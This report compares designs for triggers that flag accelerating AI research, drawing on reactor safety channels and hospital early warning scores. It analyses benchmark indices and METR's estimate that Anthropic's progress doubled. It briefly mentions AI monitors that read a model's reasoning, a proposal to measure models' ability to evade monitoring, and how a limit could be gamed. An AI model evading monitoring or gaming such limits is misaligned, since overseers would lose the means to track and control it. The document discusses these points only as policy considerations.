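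### Where the comparison breaks down

Reactor channels use nearly identical instruments, and engineers know their failure rates from thousands of tests. If one of four pressure gauges gives a different reading from the rest, it is probably broken. AI evaluations can test different skills, so the one with a different result may be the only one that tested the right skill. In the late 2026 evidence, for instance, models did well on coding tasks and badly at designing evaluations, and both results could be correct.

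The case for letting each quantity trigger a response by itself is also weaker for AI. Excessive pressure can damage a reactor regardless of the power reading, so it justifies a shutdown on its own. A high coding score is only evidence that AI may be accelerating research, not a harm in itself, so low readings on the other signals can reasonably reduce confidence in that evidence.

A reactor can recover from a mistaken shutdown more easily than an AI company could recover from a mistaken halt. Salem 1 was starting up again within three days of its first shutdown. Liu and colleagues attribute 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns between 2016 and 2023 to digital faults, about 5.6% of the total, which implies roughly 340 unexpected shutdowns in eight years. Plants plan for such interruptions. An AI company that halts development for three months can't regain its lead by restarting, and its competitors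 may not have stopped. A halt should therefore require at least two of the three signals to win their votes.

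## Benchmark indices and the estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled

AI benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers give to models, vary widely in difficulty, and few models take all of them. Their scores therefore can't be compared directly like the readings from a reactor's four pressure gauges, which all measure the same pressure. Combining the scores into one number requires estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, AECI. METR used AECI in estimating that progress at Anthropic has doubled, so any trigger that relies on that estimate also depends on how AECI works.

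### How Epoch AI calculates its index

As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and more on easier ones.

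The scores determine capability and difficulty together. Suppose every slope is 0.1, model A scores 73% on test 1 and 50% on test 2, and model B scores 73% on test 2 and 50% on test 3. By the formula, a score of 73% puts a model 10 points above the test's difficulty, and a score of 50% puts it level with the test. If we set model A at 130, test 1 is at 120 and test 2 is at 130. Model B is 10 points above test 2, so B and test 3 are both at 140. B is therefore 10 points more capable than A, which we can work out even though the models share only one test and we didn't know the tests' difficulties beforehand.

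Real scores never fit together this neatly. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks, and two models often rank in a different order from one benchmark to another. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, looking for values that make the actual scores likely. This gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

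### Weights that nobody chose

ECI is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one benchmark can offset a low score on another. Suppose two benchmarks have the same difficulty of 145, the same slope and equally noisy scores. A model that scores 73% on one and 27% on the other gets an index of 145, and so does a model that scores 50% on both. If one benchmark tests coding and the other tests research judgment, nobody could tell from the index alone which model was good at coding but had poor research judgment.

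Someone has to choose the weights in the arithmetic and geometric indices described earlier. In ECI, a benchmark's influence depends on its slope, the noise in its scores and how close its difficulty is to the model's capability. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The last two rows of this table apply the same formula to more capable models.

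| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

Between 140 and 150, ARC-AGI separates models much better than WeirdML does. By 165, models get almost everything on ARC-AGI right, so WeirdML is more useful, and the two benchmarks' effective weights have changed without anyone deciding to change them.

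Small errors also matter more on a saturated benchmark. On ARC-AGI, scoring 52% instead of 48% corresponds to less than one point of ECI, but scoring 99% instead of 95% corresponds to about eight. A few mistakes in the answer key could account for that four-point difference in score. Scores on other benchmarks reduce the effect of such errors, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

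That requirement makes sense for an index but causes a problem when the index is used as a trigger. A model that saturates nearly every test has no ECI until somebody writes harder tests, and a regulator would want to know about exactly this kind of model. A trigger based on an ECI threshold should count such a model as having passed it.

### Anthropic's version

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online reference page, Anthropic's version (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic joins its scores to Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets have few results in common, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. In the invented example, everything we know about the gap between models A and B comes from test 2, so a fault in that test would make the estimated gap wrong. The small overlap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's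 data matters less for the growth of AECI over time, which mostly compares Anthropic's models with one another.

AECI has more tests than ECI and includes unreleased models, which makes it better suited to an early warning. But outsiders can't rerun the internal tests, and Anthropic chooses the tests and trains the models being tested.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to AECI over time, one before a breakpoint and one after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI, describes detecting acceleration this way. Epoch AI acknowledges that the paper's method assumes a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be more gradual. If progress is speeding up month by month, a single line through the recent period averages the slower early months with the faster late ones, and so understates the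 current pace.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR conducted the assessment it published on November 5. METR spent eleven weeks on the project with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for the data analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

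METR's main public evidence is that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses that METR tried gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 is the less trustworthy figure.

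METR combined the index with the rest of its evidence and judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for noise in the scores but not for the chance that METR chose the wrong analysis. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and answers.

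METR weighed the index against evidence that included measurements from each stage of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up staff, and forecasts for a future model. It did not use a formula to get from 1.9 to "about twice". According to Mowshowitz, the METR team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is mildly reassuring.

METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration is also a judgment. At that share, AI alone makes progress 1.24 times as fast if the true overall speedup is 1.3 times, and 2.6 times as fast if it is 3 times.

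### What the redactions leave unchecked

Anthropic said it redacted most of METR's best evidence to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR kept the right to reveal when its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

The public still can't check two important steps in METR's reasoning. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speedup are redacted. Mowshowitz notes that METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue, is redacted too. According to Globaia, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

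*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out that one Anthropic researcher quoted in METR's report favored an explanation other than AI, but that Anthropic redacted the explanation. Two of the eleven researchers quoted mentioned hiring.

The one public cross-check is rough. Anthropic staff informally report that AI multiplies their labor about twelvefold, surprisingly close to the tenfold increase that Cotra estimates is needed to double overall progress. But informal reports are probably no better than the staff survey that METR dismissed in May.

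### The same progress at three trigger levels

Suppose a regulator had written a trigger that fires when AECI grows at 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times its old rate. The table applies each version to seven published estimates. Two of the estimates come from dprkay, who redrew METR's graph under different assumptions about how progress changed when Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored far above its predecessors.

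| Analysis | Estimated ratio | Fires at 1.5? | Fires at 2? | Fires at 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, lowest alternative | 1.1 | No | No | No |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 | No | No | No |
| dprkay, one-off jump at Mythos and then a steeper trend | 1.63 | Yes | No | No |
| dprkay, steeper trend starting ten weeks after Mythos | 1.69 | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, before the newest unreleased models | 1.7 | Yes | No | No |
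| METR, main analysis | 1.9 | Yes | No | No |
| METR, highest alternative | 2.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice of analysis can change whether a trigger fires at all three levels. A trigger at 1.5 fires under five of the seven analyses, and triggers at 2 and 2.5 each fire under one. Anthropic's actual progress is the same in every row, though the analyses differ in which models they include. The counts aren't probabilities, because the analyses overlap and some are more sensible than others.

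METR's overall judgment of "about twice" doesn't settle the middle column either, because whether a trigger at 2 would fire depends on whether "about" meant slightly above or below.

Whether a trigger fires can depend on which figure from a single analysis is used. With trigger levels of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the lower end of METR's interval, 1.5, just reaches the lowest level, the central estimate of 1.9 passes only that level, and the upper end, 2.8, passes all three. If we treat 1.9 as the midpoint and read the interval as a range of probabilities, the true ratio has about a 98% chance of being above 1.5, a 40% chance of being above 2, and an 8% chance of being above 2.5. A regulator could define the trigger as a probability, for example to fire when the chance of a doubling reaches 30%. That avoids treating 1.97 and 2 as different findings, but the regulator still has to choose which analysis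 to take the probability from.

The baseline matters just as much. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies began developing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls in this faster period. If both accelerations had happened on one index, the recent pace would be about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024, and all three triggers would fire.

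That earlier acceleration would also have set off a trigger set at 1.5. That alarm would probably have been false, since a new training method explains the acceleration better than AI doing its own research does.

A regulator can prevent most of these disputes by publishing the method before the data arrive. The method would have to specify which models count, what period forms the baseline, how to choose the breakpoint and which estimate to compare with the trigger level. The breakpoint needs particular care because analysts who try many dates and keep the one with the largest change in slope will find some acceleration in almost any noisy series.

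### Level and growth rate

A trigger can use an index in two ways. A level trigger fires when a model reaches a fixed score, such as 160. A growth-rate trigger fires when scores rise faster than some multiple of their earlier pace.

A level trigger needs only one model's score, but a growth-rate trigger needs several, because two noisy scores give a very poor estimate of a slope. Suppose a company's index has been rising 15 points a year and the pace doubles to 30. The company finishes a model every two months, and each model's score typically falls about 2 points above or below the trend by chance. Even if we know the old pace exactly, it takes a while to establish the new pace.

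| Models since the change | Months from first to last | Typical error in the estimated pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 17 points a year |
| 3 | 4 | 8.5 points a year |
| 4 | 6 | 5.4 points a year |
| 5 | 8 | 3.8 points a year |
| 6 | 10 | 2.9 points a year |

A common standard requires a difference to be at least twice its typical error. By that standard, it takes four models to show that the pace has risen from 15 at all, and six to show that it has risen by more than half. If the index was at 150 when the pace doubled, a level trigger at 160 would fire after about four months, before the growth-rate trigger had enough data.

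But the level trigger would also fire after eight months with no acceleration, so it can't show that research has sped up. It does show that models have become capable, which matters if the concern is what a capable model could do.

Real delays have been longer than in this example. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025 and published its estimate 13 months later. Epoch AI's data on the April 2024 acceleration include a model released 19 months later, in November 2025. In a separate study published in April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later scores, starting only once each curve had at least four or five data points to fit.

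Unreleased models can shorten the wait because they add recent data. Mowshowitz notes that including them raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models in METR's graph are different versions of models Anthropic had released, since they have the same dates. If so, they probably share errors with the released versions, and they add less information than two new models would.

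More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If a company tests twice as many variants and the analysts keep only the record scores, it gets twice as many chances at a lucky result. Epoch AI guarded against this by repeating its analysis with data that gave busy periods no extra weight.

If an agency used the level of AECI as its capability signal and the growth rate of AECI as its speedup signal, leaked test questions could inflate both. Under a two-of-three rule, that single fault could fire the trigger.

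### Perplexity as a single yardstick

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits that rely much more heavily on one measurement. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

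The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.90 means the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 41%. At 0.70, the probability is about 50%.

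*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's central passage, in which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit based on perplexity "and other measurements" until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

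Perplexity has two advantages as a trigger. Nobody has to keep writing harder questions, and it is a leading signal because it can be measured after pretraining, before the model has learned to work as an agent.

Its weakness is that companies also improve models after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. On December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them:

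- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning.
- A company can shift the figure by changing its training or the format of the test.
- A limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan's evidence for the first drawback is strong. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. The figures for OpenAI's models differ even more.

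| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable on the index.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, ECI at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the top ECI score overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, and companies under a cap would have more reason to improve their models in other ways.

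Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would fix this if everyone used the same text.

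Loss can also give a very different estimate of acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A growth-rate trigger based on that ratio would easily fire at thresholds of 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

That doesn't mean OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI was making most of its progress after pretraining. The old rate was so low that any revival of pretraining would produce a large ratio. If the old rate had been 0.03 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 5.2. OpenAI also admits that it measured perplexity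 on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden change could be an artifact.

Kaplan instead proposes that companies track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's limits would also use other measurements, so the two proposals differ less than they seem to. Under both, companies would need a rule for combining the measurements. If they had to stop only when every measurement passed its limit, a company could keep its loss just above the limit and continue improving its models through reinforcement learning indefinitely.

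### What averaging gains and what it hides

The main reason to use an index instead of a single benchmark is that averaging reduces error. If one benchmark's measure of a model's capability is typically off by 6 points, the average of nine equally accurate benchmarks with independent errors will typically be off by about 2. One leaked or badly written test also distorts the result much less. An index lasts longer too, because new benchmarks can replace saturated ones without restarting the series.

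The errors are only partly independent, though. A company that trains its models to do well on benchmarks in general will raise many scores at once. dprkay points out that there may also be a bias toward steady trends, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

A more serious objection is that an index can hide a jump in the one ability that matters. Suppose ten equally influential benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 50% on all of them. Its successor scores 90% on one and still 50% on the rest. That is a gain of 22 points on one ability, but the index rises by only about 2. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year that dprkay cites for AECI, that rise would take less than four weeks.

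Models might leap ahead on only one benchmark, such as a test of the ability to design AI evaluations, which they lacked when METR tested for it in November. If the rest of the research had been waiting on people to do that work, the leap could speed up the whole company, yet a trigger based on the index would not go off. A regulator could publish the separate scores and add an override for abilities that seem to be bottlenecks, but it would have to guess which abilities those are before the leap happens.

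## Hospital warning scores that add up signs but let one extreme sign decide

An average can hide one extreme reading in a hospital patient or an AI index. British hospitals address this with the National Early Warning Score, a compensatory index with an override. A nurse adds up points for several vital signs, and the total determines who comes to the bedside and how quickly, but one very abnormal sign is enough to bring a doctor. Researchers have counted the extra alarms this override causes and the extra patients it identifies.

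### How NEWS2 scores a patient

The Royal College of Physicians (2017), a British professional body for doctors, publishes the current version, NEWS2. England's health service made it compulsory for adults in acute hospitals in 2019. Nurses measure six signs and note whether the patient needs extra oxygen. The college's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), gives more points the further a reading is from normal. (Some patients with lung disease have a different oxygen scale.)

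| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
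| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The response depends on the total, with one exception:

| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| Total of 1–4 | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to call for help |
| 3 points on any one sign | Urgent review, usually by a ward doctor |
| Total of 5–6 | Urgent review by a doctor or specialist nurse, who decides whether to call the critical care team |
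| Total of 7 or more | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

An invented patient, two days after an operation, has a systolic blood pressure of 88 and a pulse of 96. She is alert and takes 16 breaths a minute, her temperature is 36.8 °C, and her oxygen saturation is 97% without extra oxygen. She gets 3 points for blood pressure and 1 for pulse, a total of 4. On that total alone, a nurse would decide whether to call anyone. But the 3 points for blood pressure trigger the override, which brings a doctor, who might find that she is bleeding internally.

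Another patient could reach a total of 4 with 22 breaths a minute (2 points), a pulse of 96 (1 point) and a temperature of 38.4 °C (1 point). No single sign scores 3, so the decision stays with the nurse.

Without the override, no single sign could trigger an urgent review, because each adds at most 3 points and the threshold is 5. Speedup had the same problem in the invented AI index. Low oxygen is a partial exception, because the chart scores both the low saturation and the extra oxygen given to treat it. A patient whose saturation is still 91% while on extra oxygen therefore scores 5.

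NEWS2 also has a human override. If staff are worried about a patient, the college tells them to call for help whatever the score.

### What the override adds

NEWS grew out of an earlier score that researchers built from 198,755 sets of observations in Portsmouth, choosing points so that the total would predict death within 24 hours. The group that turned it into NEWS added the override by consensus, on clinical grounds rather than statistical ones.

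In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important* (2015), Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues tested the effect of letting one extreme sign decide, using 942,887 sets of observations from 45,678 hospital stays, again in Portsmouth. The hospital hadn't been using this override, so they could calculate what it would have added. Calls to doctors would have risen by 40%, from 220 to 307 a day. Those calls would have preceded 3% more deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care admissions, 3.08 a day instead of 2.99. The override would therefore have caught one more event about every 11 days, with roughly 970 extra calls over that time.

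Two later studies allow the same calculation. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, used the first score from each day of a patient's stay at a Birmingham hospital, for a total of 258,678 scores and 580 deaths or intensive care admissions. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, followed 511 frail older patients in Belgium. Most of the events they counted were urgent treatments, such as antibiotics or oxygen, which are far more common than deaths.

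| Study | Alerts: total only | Alerts: with override | Caught: total only | Caught: with override | Extra alerts per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues | 220 a day | 307 a day | 2.99 a day | 3.08 a day | About 970 |
| Pankhurst and colleagues | 13,793 | 21,833 | 268 | 288 | 402 |
| Baeyens and colleagues | 523 | 879 | 191 correct alerts | 225 correct alerts | About 10 |

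The last column varies widely because the studies counted different things. But in all three, the override's extra alerts were much less useful than the ones hospitals would have had anyway. Without the override, it took about 74 alerts to catch one case in Portsmouth, 51 in Birmingham and 3 in Belgium.

A hospital that wants to catch more patients can do better by lowering the threshold for the total score than by letting one extreme sign override it. In Birmingham, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4, with no override, would have caught 50 more events, with about 254 extra alerts for each additional event. The override caught 20 more, with 402 extra alerts for each.

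The override probably adds so little partly because vital signs tend to change together. When blood pressure falls dangerously low, the pulse and breathing usually change too, so the total often reaches 5 anyway. Another likely reason is that 3 points for one sign isn't very extreme. The college calls a single 3 "unusual," but in Portsmouth 3.8% of all observation sets had one alongside a total of only 3 or 4. In the earlier AI example, the override appeared to add almost no false alarms because each signal falsely passed its extreme level in only 0.1% of reviews.

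Jarvis and colleagues also compared the odds of an event within 24 hours, setting the odds at a total of 5 to 1:

| Total | With one sign scoring 3 | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The total score matters more than whether one sign is extreme. Yet a patient whose total of 3 comes from a single sign gets a doctor, even though their odds of a bad outcome are about a quarter of those that normally justify calling one. A patient with a total of 4 spread over several signs doesn't get a doctor, although their odds appear higher than the first patient's. That difference could be due to chance.

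Jarvis and colleagues suggest making the override levels more extreme, perhaps setting each where its risk matches that of a total score of 5. Of the single signs, only a very low temperature clearly carried more risk than a total of 5, and only for cardiac arrest. They accept that some readings are so bad that nobody should wait for a total. Their data may also understate the danger of a single extreme sign, because worried nurses could call for help at any score, and early treatment may have prevented some events.

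The college kept the override in 2017 anyway. Others have weakened or dropped it:

- The US Veterans Health Administration tells staff that a single 3 shouldn't lead to action by itself, according to Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*.
- Baeyens and colleagues recommend that a single 3 lead to an immediate recheck of all the vital signs.
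- British sepsis guidance, as Primary Care Notebook summarizes it, moves patients with a total of 5 or 6 into the high-risk group if one sign is extreme. The extreme sign strengthens a total that is already worrying.

The recheck would transfer well to AI. When one signal gives an extreme reading, a rule could require a second evaluator to repeat the measurement before anyone considers a more disruptive response.

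An override may also be more useful for AI than for patients, because a nurse can measure all six signs within minutes, whereas some of the readings behind a low AI total may be old or missing.

### Alarm fatigue

After enough false alarms, staff respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. Each false alarm therefore wastes a visit and makes the next real alarm less likely to get a prompt response. The studies of the override all warn about alarm fatigue, but they count alerts and don't measure how many of them staff would ignore.

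If each review takes an hour, as Pankhurst and colleagues assumed, answering every alert at a total of 5 or more would occupy 7.8 full-time clinicians for every 100 occupied beds. The override would raise that to 11. Many of these alerts are repeats. Totals of 5 or more produced about 38 alerts a day per 100 patients, but only 12 patients accounted for them.

A little alert fatigue would cancel the benefit. With the override, the Birmingham alerts would have caught 288 events instead of 268. If the extra alerts led staff to ignore 7% of all alerts, serious or not, the number caught would fall back to 268. In Portsmouth, ignoring 3% would be enough to cancel the benefit.

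The same effect can reverse the ranking of the AI rules in the earlier example. Suppose officials always respond at first, but each false alarm makes them 10% less likely to respond to later ones. Acceleration then begins after 20 quarterly reviews without any. The table gives the chance that the trigger fires in the next review and officials act on it.

| Rule | Trigger fires | Trigger fires and officials act |
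|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 99% | 57% |
| Two-of-three | 90% | 85% |
| All-of | 51% | 51% |

The any-of rule loses nearly all of its advantage over the all-of rule and does much worse than the two-of-three rule. The 10% figure is invented, and officials might recover their trust after a quiet year. But a comparison that ignores alarm fatigue will always make the rule with the most false alarms look better than it is.

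Gazmuri and colleagues argue that single-sign alarms need not be a burden. At their hospital near Chicago, an intensive care nurse and doctor come within ten minutes if a patient shows any one of 14 warning signs. Of 182 calls, 122 led to a transfer to a higher level of care, so most calls were useful. Only 10 of the patients would have reached 7 points on NEWS, the level at which the Veterans Health Administration calls the emergency team. The hospital had just three cardiac arrests in 3,554 admissions.

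This is decent evidence that staff will keep answering an any-of alarm if it is usually right, but it isn't good evidence that the any-of rule beats NEWS. Gazmuri and colleagues looked only at patients for whom somebody had called, so they can't tell how many others either system would have flagged. The study also had no comparison group, and a low rate of cardiac arrests could have many causes.

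### Counting rules for sepsis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by an infection, and doctors have tried two counting rules to spot it. The older one, SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome), requires two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. Kaukonen and colleagues (2015) found that it missed about one in eight of roughly 110,000 patients with an infection and organ failure. In 2016 an expert group introduced qSOFA, which requires two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

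Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *National Early Warning Score Does Not Accurately Predict Mortality*, pooled 21 studies of 107,008 patients with infections outside intensive care. Sensitivity is the share of deaths the rule had flagged, and specificity is the share of survivors it had not flagged. All 21 studies scored NEWS, 16 also scored qSOFA and 10 scored SIRS, so the rules were tested on overlapping but not identical groups of patients. The table therefore adds a Thai hospital study, *Performance of Early Sepsis Screening Tools for Timely Diagnosis and Antibiotic Stewardship* (2025), which applied every rule to the same patients but checked them against a diagnosis of sepsis instead of death.

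| Rule | Sensitivity, pooled studies | Specificity, pooled studies | Sensitivity, Thai hospital | Specificity, Thai hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS, two of four | 85% | 25% | 84% | 25% |
| NEWS (NEWS2 in Thailand) | 71% | 60% | 68% | 52% |
| qSOFA, two of three | 48% | 80% | 16% | 91% |

The pooled NEWS figures are slightly flattering, because Zhang and colleagues used whichever threshold had worked best in each study.

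SIRS catches most deaths mainly because it flags nearly everyone. *A comparison of qSOFA, SIRS and NEWS* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results from 26 studies. If a patient starts with a 20% risk of dying, a positive SIRS result raises the estimated risk to 21%, a positive NEWS result to 28% and a positive qSOFA result to 39%.

Wang and colleagues therefore rate qSOFA the most accurate of the three overall. The current international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* by Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), strongly recommends NEWS, NEWS2, SIRS or the similar MEWS over qSOFA as a hospital's single screening tool. These positions are compatible because a positive qSOFA result is the strongest evidence, but qSOFA misses half the deaths, which makes it a poor screening tool when the first response is only a closer look at the patient.

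A weak rule can still save lives if people respond to it. Prescott and colleagues cite a trial of 60,055 patients in which hospital wards introduced electronic qSOFA alerts at different times, together with staff training and feedback. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by 15%, and patients without sepsis benefited too. The trial can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the training.

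### Separating the rule from the signs

SIRS and qSOFA use different signs and cutoffs, so the sepsis figures don't show that two-of-four rules are sensitive and two-of-three rules are specific. A pulse above 90 counts toward SIRS, and many people with a minor infection have one. Low blood pressure and confusion, which count toward qSOFA, often appear only when a patient is already very ill.

A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose qSOFA's three signs are independent and equally good. To produce the pooled results, each must appear in about 49% of patients who die and 29% of those who survive. The rule can then be changed without changing the quality of the signs:

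| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three (qSOFA itself) | 48% | 80% |
| Two of four, adding an equally good sign | 67% | 67% |
| One of three | 86% | 36% |
| SIRS, for comparison | 85% | 25% |

Adding a fourth sign accounts for only part of the gap between qSOFA and SIRS. Requiring one of qSOFA's signs would roughly match the sensitivity of SIRS, with fewer false alarms. So changing the number of signs required trades missed cases against false alarms, while better signs can reduce both. These comparisons assume that the signs are independent, which real vital signs aren't, so the exact figures would differ.

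Studies that keep the signs the same test the rule more cleanly. In *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues simplified 36 published scores so that each sign could take only two values, which turns a weighted score into a count. Of all the scores they compared, only the standard NEWS did better than the simplified NEWS. Nurses would make fewer arithmetic mistakes with a count, but it could create much more work for ward staff and emergency teams. The small loss of accuracy is encouraging for AI signals, because nobody can estimate their weights well.

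Letting any single sign decide has greater drawbacks. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, applied five systems to the same 1.5 million American hospital stays. When a patient who died was compared with one who survived, NEWS ranked the one who died as sicker about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. Between the Flags, a single-sign system, did so about 73% of the time. NEWS includes every sign that Between the Flags uses, but the cutoffs differ, so the rule for combining signs may not explain the whole gap. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues, in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components*, compared other single-sign systems with a NEWS threshold of 7. Some of these systems caught more events than NEWS, but those also gave more false alarms.

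In the Chicago study, 116 of the 245 signs that set off calls had no equivalent in NEWS. The second most common was staff concern about the patient's condition. Some of that system's apparent advantage therefore comes from the signs it uses, and NEWS could add those signs without becoming an any-of rule.

A count also depends on which signs people can measure. In *Sepsis incidence, suspicion, prediction and mortality in emergency medical services* (2024), SIRS caught only 28% of sepsis cases among ambulance patients, compared with 84% in the Thai hospital. Ambulance crews don't normally have a white blood cell count, so patients must show two of the remaining three signs. This probably explains part of the difference. The two groups of patients also differed, and only 78 of the ambulance patients had sepsis.

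### Learning from thousands of outcomes

Hospitals can settle many of these arguments with data, because patients deteriorate every day and staff learn the outcome within hours or weeks. They can also find out that a sensible change doesn't work. For example, NEWS2 introduced a separate oxygen scale for patients with a type of respiratory failure. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* (2019) checked the new version on 251,266 admissions and found that it predicted deaths slightly less well than the old one among patients at risk of that condition.

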